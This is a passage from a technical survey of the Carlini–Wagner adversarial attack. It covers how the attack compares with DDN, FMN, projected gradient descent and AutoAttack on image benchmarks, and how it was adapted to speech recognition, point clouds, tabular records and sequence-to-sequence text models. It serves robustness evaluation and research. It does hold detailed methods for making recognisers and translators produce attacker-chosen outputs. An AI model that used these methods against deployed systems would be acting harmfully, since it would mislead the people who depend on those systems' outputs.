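| CIFAR-10 | 0.173 | 0.154 | 0.150 | **0.148** |
| ImageNet | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.38 | **0.36** |

The original attack was slow but not weak on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its full search computed an average of 54,007 gradients per image on MNIST, 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on ImageNet. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet photographs took more than 35 hours, compared with 10 minutes for 100 steps of DDN.

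The ImageNet gap is harder to interpret. Carlini and Wagner had reported an average of 0.32 for untargeted attacks on the same type of network, Inception v3, which is lower than any ImageNet figure in the table. They used different photographs and tried more values of *c*, and Rony used a rewritten version of their program. Some of the gap may therefore come from the rewriting or from trying fewer values of *c*.

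The Carlini–Wagner attack can perform much worse than current attacks on networks trained to resist attack. On a widely used adversarially trained MNIST network, Rony's full Carlini–Wagner search reached a median L2 distance of 2.11, and DDN reached 1.90. Pintor and colleagues attacked what appears to be the same network with a budget of about 1,000 passes per run, and the Carlini–Wagner attack reached 4.22 while FMN reached 1.23. The longer search halved the Carlini–Wagner distance but left it about 70% above FMN's. This comparison slightly favours FMN because Pintor and colleagues kept the best of several runs for each image, though they did the same for the other attacks. On three robust CIFAR-10 networks the differences were small, with medians of 0.67, 0.74 and 0.91 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.61, 0.69 and 0.91 for FMN.

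The Carlini–Wagner attack can still be a useful addition to a set of tests. On Rony's undefended MNIST network, accuracy at a distance of 1.5 was 42.1% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 45.2% under DDN. Taking the best result for each image from these two attacks and DeepFool lowered accuracy to 40.8%. On the adversarially trained network, accuracy was 73.0% under Carlini–Wagner, 69.9% under DDN and 67.3% under the combination of all three.

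### Why projected gradient descent and AutoAttack became the usual tests

For most defences, researchers claim a certain accuracy at a stated limit, such as an L∞ distance of 8/255, and a fixed-budget attack tests that claim directly. It also solves an easier problem, because one simple calculation moves an image back inside an L2 or L∞ limit, while no such calculation finds the nearest misclassified image. Matyasko and Chau describe projected gradient descent as fast, general and accurate. Pintor and colleagues attribute its popularity partly to the ease of adapting it to a new defence. An evaluator can change its loss without rebalancing that loss against a distance.

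Projected gradient descent still leaves the evaluator to choose a step size and a loss, and a poor choice makes a defence look strong. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove those choices. Its four attacks are:

- automatic projected gradient descent with cross-entropy, which reduces its own step size when progress slows
- the same method aimed at several wrong classes in turn, with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss
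- FAB, a minimum-distance attack that repeatedly approximates the class boundary as flat
- Square Attack, which changes random square patches and uses only the model's answers

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four of the suite's attacks fail on it. The settings never change, so results from different papers are comparable, which is why the public leaderboard RobustBench adopted the suite. AutoAttack does not replace an adaptive attack on an unusual defence.

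A minimum-norm attack can be stronger than a fixed-budget attack even at a fixed limit. Pintor and colleagues compared FMN, a minimum-norm attack, with projected gradient descent, a fixed-budget attack, on two ImageNet networks under three distances, with 1,000 passes each. FMN had the higher success rate in five of the six comparisons and tied in the sixth. On a ResNet-18 at an L2 limit of 0.15, for example, FMN succeeded 65.8% of the time and projected gradient descent 61.7%.

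### AttackBench

Papers that propose an attack usually choose their own models, settings and budgets, so their comparisons tend to favour the new method. AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues revised in May 2025, runs the same untargeted tests on 102 implementations of 20 attacks. It uses five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models and allows 2,000 passes per image.

For each image, Cinà and colleagues record the size of the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. The largest of these distances is ε₀. An attack's credit for an image is the amount by which its own distance falls below ε₀, or zero if it doesn't, and its score is its total credit divided by the total for the best distances. If the best distances for three images are 1, 2 and 4, then ε₀ is 4 and their total credit is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. An attack that finds distances of 1.5, 2.5 and 5 gets 2.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 4, or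 80%.

In this example, the attack scores 80%, but its changes are 25% to 50% too large, not 20%. The score also depends on the hardest image. If the test included a fourth image with a best distance of 10, the same results on the other three would give a score of 21 out of 23, or 91%. Scores are therefore more useful for ranking attacks on one model than for judging how far an attack is from the minimum.

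The next table gives L2 scores on the five CIFAR-10 models. Cinà and colleagues tested the versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack in five software libraries, but not Carlini's own program.

| Model | Carlini–Wagner, best library | Carlini–Wagner, worst library | DDN | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.0 | 65.3 | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 95.5 | 68.8 | 96.6 | 98.4 |
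| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 95.2 | 44.8 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.0 | 58.0 | 83.2 | 95.8 |
| Certified defence | 60.3 | 44.0 | 88.7 | 88.7 |

On three of the five models, the best version of the Carlini–Wagner attack scored within three points of the top attack. It scored much lower than the top attack on the certified defence and on k-winners-take-all, a defence designed to make gradients misleading. No library had the best version on every model. On average, the attack scored 81.8 in the AdvLib library and 64.8 in TorchAttacks, while DDN and automatic projected gradient descent both scored 92.9.

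Under L∞, the Carlini–Wagner attack appears in the benchmark's table of the weakest attacks, with an average score of 62.5. The targeted version of automatic projected gradient descent had the highest score, 97.6, and ordinary projected gradient descent scored 93.2. Even FGSM, which takes a single step, scored slightly higher than Carlini–Wagner, at 62.9, once Cinà and colleagues had searched for the smallest ε that worked.

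That L∞ average comes from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), whose 2018 version of the attack did not follow Carlini and Wagner's procedure, so it may not reflect how well the original performs. AdvLib's version scored 94.9 on the model adversarially trained with extra data, but only 0.6 on the confidence-calibrated model, where it fooled the model on every image but made far larger changes than necessary.

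The L0 comparison covers six implementations, none of them Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack. σ-zero, a newer gradient-based attack, ranked first, scoring 98.4 on CIFAR-10 and 99.8 on ImageNet.

### What a limit of 2,000 passes measures

AttackBench's limit of 2,000 passes allows the Carlini–Wagner attack about 1,000 steps, since each step takes a forward and a backward pass. The attack's usual settings allow 90,000 steps, and in Rony's tests the full search used between 21,000 and 54,000 on average. AttackBench therefore allowed the attack 2% to 5% of the computation it used in Rony's tests. AttackBench's scores also combine speed with final strength.

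The limit is especially severe for the L∞ procedure, which has to lower its threshold 33 times to reach 8/255. Spread evenly, 1,000 steps would allow about 30 for each threshold, not counting the additional steps needed to search for *c*.

Attacks with a fixed limit on the size of the change also had to divide their steps. Cinà and colleagues ran each one at ten different limits to find the smallest change that worked, which left about 100 steps per limit. Automatic projected gradient descent still finished at or near the top under L1, L2 and L∞. The benchmark is a fair guide for an evaluator with limited computing time, but it does not show where the Carlini–Wagner attack would rank after a full search.

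Cinà and colleagues also found that nearly all of the top-ranked attacks rescale or project the gradient, so that its size does not determine the size of the step, and that none uses a fixed step size. The original Carlini–Wagner attack has a fixed step-size setting and relies on Adam to scale its steps. Because the attacks differ in many ways, this pattern does not prove that these features cause the higher scores.

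### Differences between software libraries

The 2,000-pass limit cannot fully explain the range of Carlini–Wagner scores. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, the TorchAttacks version stopped after an average of 402 passes and scored 65.3, while AdvLib's version used almost all 2,000 and scored 96.0. ART's version computes the gradients of the two competing logits separately, which takes extra backward passes and leaves fewer steps within the same limit.

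Newer attacks have the same problem. Automatic projected gradient descent scored 90.9 under L1 on CIFAR-10 with its original code, but only about 26 in ART. Cinà and colleagues traced the drop to ART's default of five random starting points, compared with one in the original code. With five, the attack ran out of passes before it had tried smaller changes.

Other faults stopped attacks from running. The DeepFool code in TorchAttacks and the L0 version of FMN in the Foolbox library could both crash while processing a batch of images. The original code for an attack by Brendel and Bethge crashed unless the model misclassified every starting image.

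Some of the published scores are also in doubt. In the L2 tests, the TorchAttacks version of automatic projected gradient descent made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it never computed a gradient. It fooled the undefended model on 5.2% of images, yet it scored 66.2, slightly higher than the same library's Carlini–Wagner attack, which succeeded on every image. Under the benchmark's formula, an attack that does nothing should score about zero. Scores for attacks that often fail may therefore be much too high, including the 58.0 for ART's Carlini–Wagner attack on k-winners-take-all, where it succeeded only 36.9% of the time. When Cinà and colleagues processed one image at a time in an L∞ test, the TorchAttacks version of automatic projected gradient descent performed as well as the leading attacks.

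In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a follow-up from July 2025, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues draw practical lessons from the same experiments. They point out that the European AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, so a faulty attack could lead to a meaningless certificate. They recommend checking an attack's code before relying on its results, and they maintain an online leaderboard that can add new attacks without rerunning the old ones.

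### The comparison with exact minima

AttackBench measures each attack against the best result that any attack found, which may be far from the true minimum. In the 2017 experiment, Carlini and colleagues instead used minimum distances proved with the verifier Reluplex. To make the proofs possible, they used a very small MNIST network with about 20,000 weights and 24 hidden neurons in each layer. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), later methods made such exact searches more efficient, but the original search was too slow for large networks.

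On the ordinary network, the true minimum L∞ distance was on average 11.6% below the distance the Carlini–Wagner attack found. The average gap was the same on an adversarially trained version, where Reluplex finished 81 of the 90 cases. Under L1, the average gap on the adversarially trained network was 6.3%, based on 64 cases. Carlini and colleagues did not test L2, the distance metric for which the attack is best known.

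If the attack's result for an image was far above the true minimum for one target class, it was often far above it for the others as well. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the true L∞ minima were 21% to 47% below the attack's results. In the worst cases, gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest adversarial example. Random starting steps did not help much, but gradient descent found the proved minimum after a small initial step towards it. An evaluator who does not already know where the minimum is cannot choose that step, so running the attack longer or restarting it at random may not close the gap.

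The attack estimated the benefit of a defence more accurately than it estimated the distances themselves. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the true minimum distance to an adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165 on average, a factor of 4.2. The distances the attack found rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, adversarial training brought the nearest adversarial example closer.

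## Audio, point clouds and tabular data

The Carlini–Wagner objective needs only an input made of numbers and a model with usable gradients. Researchers could therefore carry it over from images to sound recordings, three-dimensional shapes and the rows of a database. They kept the gradient-based search but had to replace other parts of the attack:

| Input | Loss | Distance | What makes an input valid |
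|---|---|---|---|
| Images (the original attack) | margin loss | L0, L2 or L∞ | every pixel lies between 0 and 1 |
| Speech recordings | a loss on the whole phrase, then a margin loss for each slice of sound | L2, with a limit on peak loudness in decibels | every sample fits the 16-bit range |
| Point clouds | margin loss | L2 for moved points, Hausdorff or Chamfer for added ones | the original points all remain |
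| Tabular records | the classifier's loss plus penalties for broken rules | L2, or a cost that also counts altered fields | types, ranges and links between fields hold, and fixed fields stay the same |

### Speech recognition

A speech recogniser can output too many sentences to treat each one as a class with its own logit. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural network that transcribes speech one character at a time. It divides a recording into 50 frames per second and gives each frame a probability for every letter, the space and a blank symbol. To turn the frames into text, it merges consecutive repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so the sequence a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb".

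Several sequences can produce the same phrase, and each is called an alignment of that phrase. The phrase's probability is the sum of its alignments' probabilities. The connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which developers use to train such networks, is the negative logarithm of this sum.

Take a recording of two frames, each with a probability of 0.4 for "a" and 0.6 for blank. Three alignments give the phrase "a":

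| Alignment | Probability | Phrase |
|---|---|---|
| a, a | 0.16 | "a" |
| a, blank | 0.24 | "a" |
| blank, a | 0.24 | "a" |
| blank, blank | 0.36 | nothing |

The phrase "a" has a total probability of 0.64 and a CTC loss of 0.45. A greedy decoder picks the most likely symbol in each frame, so it outputs nothing, even though "a" is the more probable phrase. A beam-search decoder adds up the probabilities of several alignments, so it outputs "a".

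Carlini and Wagner measured the added sound δ by its loudest sample, relative to the loudest sample of the recording *x*:

dBₓ(δ) = 20·log₁₀(max |δᵢ| / max |xᵢ|)

This is L∞ distance on a logarithmic scale. At −20 dB, the peak of the added sound is a tenth of the recording's peak, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth. The measure compares only the two peaks, so the added sound can be louder than the speech in a quiet passage.

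Minimising the peak directly tends to make the optimiser oscillate, as it did with images under L∞. The audio attack therefore minimises squared L2 distance under a loudness limit τ:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + *c*·ℓ(*x* + δ, *t*) subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

Here *t* is the target phrase and ℓ is the CTC loss. As in the L∞ attack on images, the attack lowers the limit τ after each success until it can find no quieter example. The attack computes gradients through the whole recogniser, including the step that converts sound into frequencies, and adjusts all the audio samples together.

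Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, with ten random target phrases for each. They counted an attack as successful only if the transcription matched the target exactly. Every attack succeeded, at a mean distortion of −31 dB, which they compare to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The 95% interval for distortion was −45 dB to −15 dB. At −15 dB, the peak of the added sound is about 18% of the recording's peak. Each example took about an hour to produce on one graphics card, or a few minutes when the card processed ten at once.

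### A second loss for quieter examples

The CTC loss keeps falling after the attack has succeeded. If the recogniser already outputs "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", minimising this loss also makes the A more strongly an A, which uses up distortion without helping. Carlini and Wagner therefore applied a margin loss to each frame separately:

ℓᵢ = max( max{yⱼ : *j* ≠ πᵢ} − y_πᵢ , 0 )

Here *y* holds the frame's scores for the symbols, and πᵢ is the symbol wanted in frame *i*. (The printed formula has its two terms swapped, which would penalise a frame for reaching its target.) The loss for a frame is zero once its target symbol has the highest score, so the optimiser can work on the remaining frames.

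This loss needs a fixed alignment, and trying every possible one would take far too long, so the attack first finds an adversarial example with the CTC loss. It then takes the alignment the network assigns to that example and searches for a quieter example with the same alignment. It also gives each frame its own constant *c*ᵢ, because some characters are harder to produce than others, and a single constant large enough for the hardest would be needlessly large for the rest.

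The second loss lowered the mean distortion from −31 dB to −38 dB, which cuts the peak of the added sound by more than half. However, the quieter examples work reliably only against a greedy decoder. In the two-frame example, blank scores highest in both frames, so an attacker who wants silence already has a loss of zero, even though a beam-search decoder still outputs "a". In the tests, beam search usually produced a phrase closer to the target than to the original, but not an exact match.

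The same method worked on other tasks, with different amounts of distortion:

| Task | Mean distortion | Added peak as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Chosen phrase, margin loss, greedy decoder | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| 50 characters per second, the most DeepSpeech can output | −18 dB | 13% |
| Speech transcribed from classical music | −20 dB | 10% |
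| Silence transcribed from speech | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

Making the system transcribe speech as silence was the easiest task. Carlini and Wagner suggest this partly explains why longer recordings were easier to attack, since the attacker can silence unwanted sounds and keep those that fit the target. Each extra character in the target phrase required about 0.1 dB more distortion.

FGSM could spoil a transcription but not produce a chosen phrase. Its single step lowered the CTC loss quickly at first, but moving further in the same direction soon stopped helping. Nearly linear behaviour therefore explains adversarial examples less well for this recogniser than for image classifiers.

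### Noise, compression and loudspeakers

The quietest adversarial examples stopped working when random noise was added, even noise too weak to change the transcription of an ordinary recording. Carlini and Wagner made examples that survived noise at −30 dB by requiring higher confidence and averaging over random noise during the search. This raised the distortion by about 10 dB, roughly tripling its peak. To make examples that survived MP3 compression, they treated the compression as the identity function on the backward pass, which raised the distortion by about 15 dB, or a factor of 5.6.

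None of their examples worked after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again, so the attack was limited to sound files passed directly to the recogniser. Earlier "hidden voice commands" did work when played aloud, but they were newly synthesised sounds rather than altered recordings.

*CommanderSong*, another attack from 2018, altered existing audio and did work over the air. According to *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019), its developers tested it only on music clips. That paper also says that every earlier speech-to-text attack took several hours per example, although Carlini and Wagner reported one hour. It adds that no existing method combined low noise, robustness and a running time of minutes. In 2019, an attacker could therefore fool a speech recogniser through a loudspeaker in some conditions, but only with more noise and a long computation.

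### Moving and adding points in three dimensions

A point cloud describes an object as a set of points on its surface, each with three coordinates. Depth cameras and the laser scanners on self-driving cars produce point clouds. The points have no fixed order, and their number can vary. In *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) attacked PointNet, a network that computes a list of features for every point and keeps only the largest value of each feature across the cloud. The points that supply these values, which they call critical points, determine the network's output.

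Their attack minimises the margin loss with κ = 0 plus a distance multiplied by λ. Szegedy and colleagues also put the weight on the distance in their 2013 formulation. A ten-step binary search finds a suitable λ for each example. There is no pixel range to enforce, but the attacker may not remove any points, so the cloud still covers the object.

In the simplest version, the attacker moves existing points. Each moved point has a known original position, so L2 distance works as it does for images. Adding points is harder to measure, because a new point has no original position to compare it with. Xiang and colleagues used the squared distance from each added point to the nearest original point, and took either the largest of these distances (the Hausdorff distance) or their average (the Chamfer measure).

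Suppose the object has points at (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and the attacker adds two more:

| Added points | Squared distances to the nearest original | Hausdorff | Chamfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0.3, 0) | 0 and 0.09 | 0.09 | **0.045** |
| (0, 0.25, 0) and (1, 0.25, 0) | 0.0625 and 0.0625 | **0.0625** | 0.0625 |

Hausdorff distance favours two added points that are both moderately close to the surface, while the Chamfer measure tolerates one stray point if the other stays on the surface. In the experiments, the attack added an average of 88 points with Hausdorff distance and 51 with the Chamfer measure, but the Chamfer measure left more obvious outliers.

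Searching all of space for useful positions is impractical, so the attack starts by placing copies of the critical points on top of the originals. The copies have no effect at first because they cannot raise the largest value of any feature. The optimiser then shifts them, and the attacker discards any that have barely moved.

Xiang and colleagues ran 2,250 targeted attacks on ModelNet40, a collection of computer models of everyday objects. Each point cloud had 1,024 points and fitted inside a ball of radius 1. Moving points and adding scattered points both succeeded every time. The mean L2 distance for moving points was 0.30, which would move each point by about 0.01 if spread evenly.

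They then tried adding only one to three compact groups of points, shaped like balls or miniature aeroplanes, which an observer might take for separate objects. These attacks started from regions important for recognising the *target* class.

| Number of groups added | Clusters: success | Miniature aeroplanes: success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8% | 54.6% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 97.3% |

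Only one of these six success rates is above 99%, although the paper's abstract claims this for all targeted attacks. A single cluster also had to be large, with its two farthest points 0.54 apart on average, compared with 0.18 for each cluster when there were three.

The examples rarely transferred to other models, even when any wrong answer counted as a success. Clouds with moved points fooled PointNet++, a successor to PointNet, 3.9% of the time. The highest rate was 48.3%, for clouds with three added clusters, tested on a PointNet trained from different starting weights. Xiang and colleagues suggest that these models have special properties that prevent transfer. Low confidence may also explain the result, because their attack stops raising the target class's score once it equals the highest other score, and low-confidence examples transfer poorly between image classifiers too. A test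 with a higher κ would have distinguished between the two explanations.

They also left open how an attacker could create such points in the real world. A scanner samples different points on an object's surface each time, so it may miss the ones the attack chose. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019) tries to make the surface itself adversarial by moving each point perpendicular to it. Its tests rebuild a solid surface from the altered points and sample it again, and some also 3D-print the object and scan the print. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) proposes a gradient attack that adapts its step size and works on random parts of the cloud.

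### Records whose fields depend on each other

A row of a table mixes different kinds of values, such as amounts, yes-or-no answers and categories, and some values constrain others. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, give the example of a detector that judges web pages by features such as the share of links that lead nowhere. An attack on the features might return a record that no web page could have, such as one in which a yes-or-no field is 0.5, or in which 100% of the links lead nowhere and 20% lead to other sites.

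The table below adds those impossible values to an invented record. The detector's margin for "phishing" starts at 2.0 logits, and each change reduces it in proportion to the size of the change.

| Field | Original | Unconstrained result | Reduction in the lead | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page opens an email program | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | must be 0 or 1 |
| Empty links | 70% | 100% | 0.9 | the two shares add up to 120% |
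| Links to other sites | 30% | 20% | 0.2 | the two shares add up to 120% |
| Age of the web address | 12 days | 40 days | 0.3 | the attacker cannot change it |

The changes reduce the lead by 2.2 logits, so the attack appears to succeed. To repair the record, the attacker has to restore the age to 12 days. The attacker could also lower the share of links to other sites to zero, which reduces the lead by 0.6 instead of 0.2. The outcome then depends on how the attacker rounds the first field. The detector still catches the page if the field is rounded to 1, for a total reduction of 1.5, but misses it if the field is rounded to 0, for a total of 3.1. With 30 such fields, there would be about a billion ways to round them.

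One remedy is to include the rules in the loss. CAPGD, a version of projected gradient descent for tables, translates every rule into a differentiable penalty (*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, 2025). For the two shares of links, a suitable penalty would be max(empty + external − 100%, 0), which is 20 percentage points for the record above. Carlini and Wagner had used a similar penalty to evade the density detector. Penalties become harder to balance as the number of rules grows. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists 14 rules for a dataset of phishing addresses and 360 for one of botnet traffic.

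CaFA repairs the record after the attack instead. It first learns rules from the data, each a combination of conditions that should never occur together, and tolerates a few exceptions because real data contain errors. The attack then tries to change few fields by small amounts, while keeping each field within its allowed type and range. Finally, a logic solver adjusts the resulting record so that it obeys the learned rules.

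An earlier study led by Sheatsley concluded that rules of this kind protected models, because attacks that obeyed them succeeded at most 60% of the time. Ben-Tov and colleagues used the same method of learning rules, but their attack succeeded 87.6% of the time, so much of the apparent protection had come from the weakness of the earlier attack.

### The attack's components on seven datasets

Sheatsley and colleagues used their 576 recombined attacks to test whether attacks that work well on one kind of data also work well on another. For each limit on the size of the change to the input, they found the lowest model accuracy that any attack produced. They then ranked the attacks by how close they came to these minimums.

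Under L∞, the ranking of attacks on MNIST was almost the same as on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and the rankings on the two network-traffic datasets also almost matched. Under L0, rankings were similar across most datasets. The ranking on CIFAR-10 did not match the ranking on any other dataset under any distance. An evaluator therefore cannot use attacks' results on photographs to choose one for network traffic.

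Attack rankings also changed when the model was adversarially trained. On MNIST under L2, the ten best attacks against the ordinary network had a median rank of 445th out of 576 against the adversarially trained one. Attacks using cross-entropy loss gained most on adversarially trained models, possibly because the training had used the same loss.

The margin loss did poorly on ordinary models. Of 472 significant comparisons between losses, it did better in 18%, cross-entropy in 34%, and lowering the correct class's logit in 47%. But Sheatsley and colleagues fixed the constant *c* at 1 for every dataset because searching for it would have taken too long, so this result applies to the margin loss without its usual tuning. Their version of the full Carlini–Wagner attack also lacked this tuning. It ranked 69th of 192 L2 attacks on MNIST and needed twice the distance of the best one.

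Their results for the difference-of-logits-ratio loss have a different problem. That loss needs a third-largest logit, but for data with only two classes they used the second-largest instead. The numerator and denominator then have the same absolute value, so the loss is always −1 or 1. It was bound to fail on two-class tasks such as phishing detection because it has no useful gradient there.

These experiments kept every value between 0 and 1 but did not enforce rules between fields, so many of the altered records may have been impossible. They compare how well attacks search a space of numbers.

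### Benchmarks since 2024

He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, ran the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack and four others on 11 tabular datasets and four types of model. Its success varied widely by dataset. On electricity-market data it fooled three of the four models almost every time, but on some numerical datasets it barely did better than random noise. It rarely changed categorical fields, because switching categories in a one-hot encoding means lowering one entry from 1 to 0 and raising another from 0 to 1, which is a large change in L2 distance.

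The attack's settings probably explain part of this. He and colleagues allowed 100 steps in total, ten for each of ten values of *c*, which is a tiny fraction of the usual search. They also praise the attack for staying close to the original records, with L2 distances of 0.00 to 0.13 on census data, compared with 0.64 or more for the L∞ attacks. However, some of the smallest distances are signs of failure. Against logistic regression on one speech dataset, the distance was zero because the attack returned the original records unchanged.

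In a benchmark by Simonetto and colleagues, resistance to unconstrained attacks did not predict resistance to constrained ones among ordinarily trained networks. The constrained attack combined CAPGD with a genetic search, which recombines and selects candidate records, and the benchmark counted only results that obeyed the dataset's rules. On phishing addresses, five ordinarily trained networks had accuracies of 92.5% to 94.4%, but their robust accuracies ranged from 8.9% to 58.0%. All the malware classifiers kept at least 92% accuracy under attack, and the paper calls them completely robust. However, the malware dataset has 24,222 fields, most of them involved in every rule, so the attack may have failed to find valid examples that exist.

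Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, measured the effect of the rules directly on 1,000 records of network traffic. Their model used two numerical fields and two categorical ones, the protocol and the state of the connection. They ran HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the model's answers, with and without a final step that rounds whole-number fields and keeps exactly one category active. The table also includes A2PM, a method that respects such rules as it works:

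| Untargeted attack | Records misclassified | Median distance |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, unconstrained | 81.8% | 147.2 |
| HopSkipJump, repaired at the end | 42.9% | 4.0 |
| A2PM | **89.2%** | **2.05** |

The unconstrained attack put values as high as 247,739 into fields that can hold only 0 or 1. Repairing its results to follow the data's rules halved the success rate, but A2PM did better than either version and took a fraction of a second. The attack itself, rather than any protection from the rules, caused the low rate after repair.

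Unconstrained attacks can make a model look too weak or too strong, depending on how an evaluator counts impossible records. If those records count as successes, the attacks defeat this model 81.8% of the time. When Silva and colleagues gave unrealistic records less weight, that rate fell to 0.12%, and the model scored 83 out of 100 for robustness against the unconstrained attacks. It scored 65 against the constrained attacks, and only 13 when the researchers used the most effective of these for each aim. Their rules cover single fields, and they leave links between fields to future work.

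One study could not run the Carlini–Wagner attack on its model, CatBoost, because CatBoost is built from decision trees and has no gradients. ZOO, the attack's query-based counterpart, did not change any predictions, probably because a decision tree's output is constant between thresholds.

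## Text and other sequences of symbols

An attacker can brighten a pixel by 0.01 and still have a valid image, but text can't be changed by such small amounts. A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The order of the list is arbitrary, so if "film" is entry 2,143, entry 2,144 might be "treaty", and there is no entry between them. To use gradients, an attacker has to change real numbers elsewhere in the model and then turn the result back into tokens.

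### Embeddings and the rounding gap

A neural language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. The rest of the network is a differentiable function of these numbers, so the Carlini–Wagner attack can change them as it changes pixels. However, the altered embeddings may not correspond to real tokens, because only the embeddings in the model's table do.

Suppose a classifier labels a film review negative, and the attacker may replace the word "dull". Each embedding has two coordinates, and "negative" leads "positive" by 2 − 2*e*₁ logits, where *e*₁ is the first coordinate. The attack moves along that coordinate and stops just past the boundary at 1:

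| Point | Coordinates | Lead of "negative" | Distance from the attack's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" (original) | (0, 0) | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| Attack's result | (1.05, 0) | −0.1 | 0 |
| "slow" | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| "gentle" | (1.4, 1.5) | −0.8 | 1.54 |

The token nearest to the attack's result is "slow", which makes the review negative again. "Gentle" would have worked, but it lies well away from the attack's path. Raising κ does not help until the attack has moved to about 2.77, nearly three times the distance to the boundary, where "gentle" becomes the nearest token. Rounding to the nearest token moved the word by more than half the length of the attack's own change, whereas rounding an image moves each value by at most half a brightness level.

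### Losses for whole sentences

*Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) attacks sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one sequence into another, such as a summary or a translation. At each output position, the model assigns a logit to every word in its vocabulary. As in speech recognition, there are too many possible outputs to treat each one as a class, so the attack has two narrower goals.

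The first is to change the word at every output position. If *s*ₜ is the original word at position *t* and *z*ₜ holds the logits there, the loss is:

Σₜ max( *z*ₜ(*s*ₜ) − max{*z*ₜ(*y*) : *y* ≠ *s*ₜ} , −ε )

This is an untargeted margin loss applied at each position, with ε in place of κ. Once the original word's logit is ε below the highest logit of any other word, that position no longer affects the search.

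The second goal is to make chosen keywords appear anywhere in the output. A single word can matter a great deal. In a German translation, replacing "hilft" with "verhaftet" turns a policeman who helps protesters into one who arrests them. For keywords *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on, the loss is:

Σᵢ minₜ max( max{*z*ₜ(*y*) : *y* ≠ *k*ᵢ} − *z*ₜ(*k*ᵢ) , −ε )

The minimum selects the position where each keyword is closest to winning. Suppose two keywords trail the leading word by these amounts:

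| Keyword | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "police" | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| "arrest" | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Both keywords would compete for position 2. Cheng and colleagues therefore close a position once a keyword has won it, so if "police" takes position 2, "arrest" aims for position 3. (The printed formula also closes the position to the keyword that won it, but the description applies the rule only to the remaining keywords.)

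### Rounding after every step

When Cheng and colleagues searched freely among embeddings and rounded only at the end, the keyword attack failed on all 100 sequences they tried. They switched to projected gradient descent, which rounds every word to a real embedding after each step, and added two penalties:

minimise *L*(*X* + δ) + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖₂ + λ₂ Σᵢ minⱼ ‖*x*ᵢ + δᵢ − *w*ⱼ‖₂

Here *L* is one of the two losses, *X* is the whole input, *x*ᵢ is the embedding of its *i*th word, δᵢ is the change to that word, and the *w*ⱼ are the embeddings in the table.

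The first penalty, the group penalty, keeps most words unchanged. It uses the length of each word's change, not its square. Squared L2 distance is almost zero for small changes, so with a squared penalty nearly every word would move a little, and rounding could turn many of them into other words. After each gradient step, the attack applies a shrinkage rule like EAD's, but to whole words instead of single pixels. With a shrinkage of 0.5, a change of (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, becomes zero, while (3, 4) shrinks to (2.7, 3.6).

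The second penalty pulls each word's vector towards the nearest real embedding, because the search tends to drift into regions with few or no real embeddings. The penalty is zero at a real embedding, so it affects the search only between roundings.

A drawback of frequent rounding is that the attack has to take steps large enough to reach another word. In the film review example, a step of less than 0.56 from "dull" along the first coordinate rounds back to "dull".

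### Results on summaries and translations

The table gives results for 1,000 news texts from the Gigaword collection and for 500 sentences translated from English to German:

| Goal | Summaries: success | Input words changed | Translations: success | Input words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change every position | 86.0% | 2.2 | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 99.8% | 2.0 | 100% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 96.5% | 5.0 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
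| Three keywords | 43.0% | 8.9 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

The news texts averaged 30 words and the sentences for translation 11.5, so forcing three keywords into the output meant replacing about 30% of the words in a news text and 46% in a sentence for translation. The first goal is also easier than it sounds, because it only requires the word at each position to change. One summary changed from "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" to "a vision for the world", which counts as a complete change although the two share three words.

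Cheng and colleagues conclude that sequence-to-sequence models are intrinsically more robust than image classifiers. They point out that some output sentences seem impossible to produce, and that a reader can notice even one replaced word. Their results support the narrower claim that forcing several chosen words into a sentence is harder than forcing one of ten image classes, which is a less demanding goal. They left out the untargeted attack, which only has to change the output somehow, because it could easily succeed every time. Changes to text are easier to notice than changes to images, but that does not make the model itself more robust.

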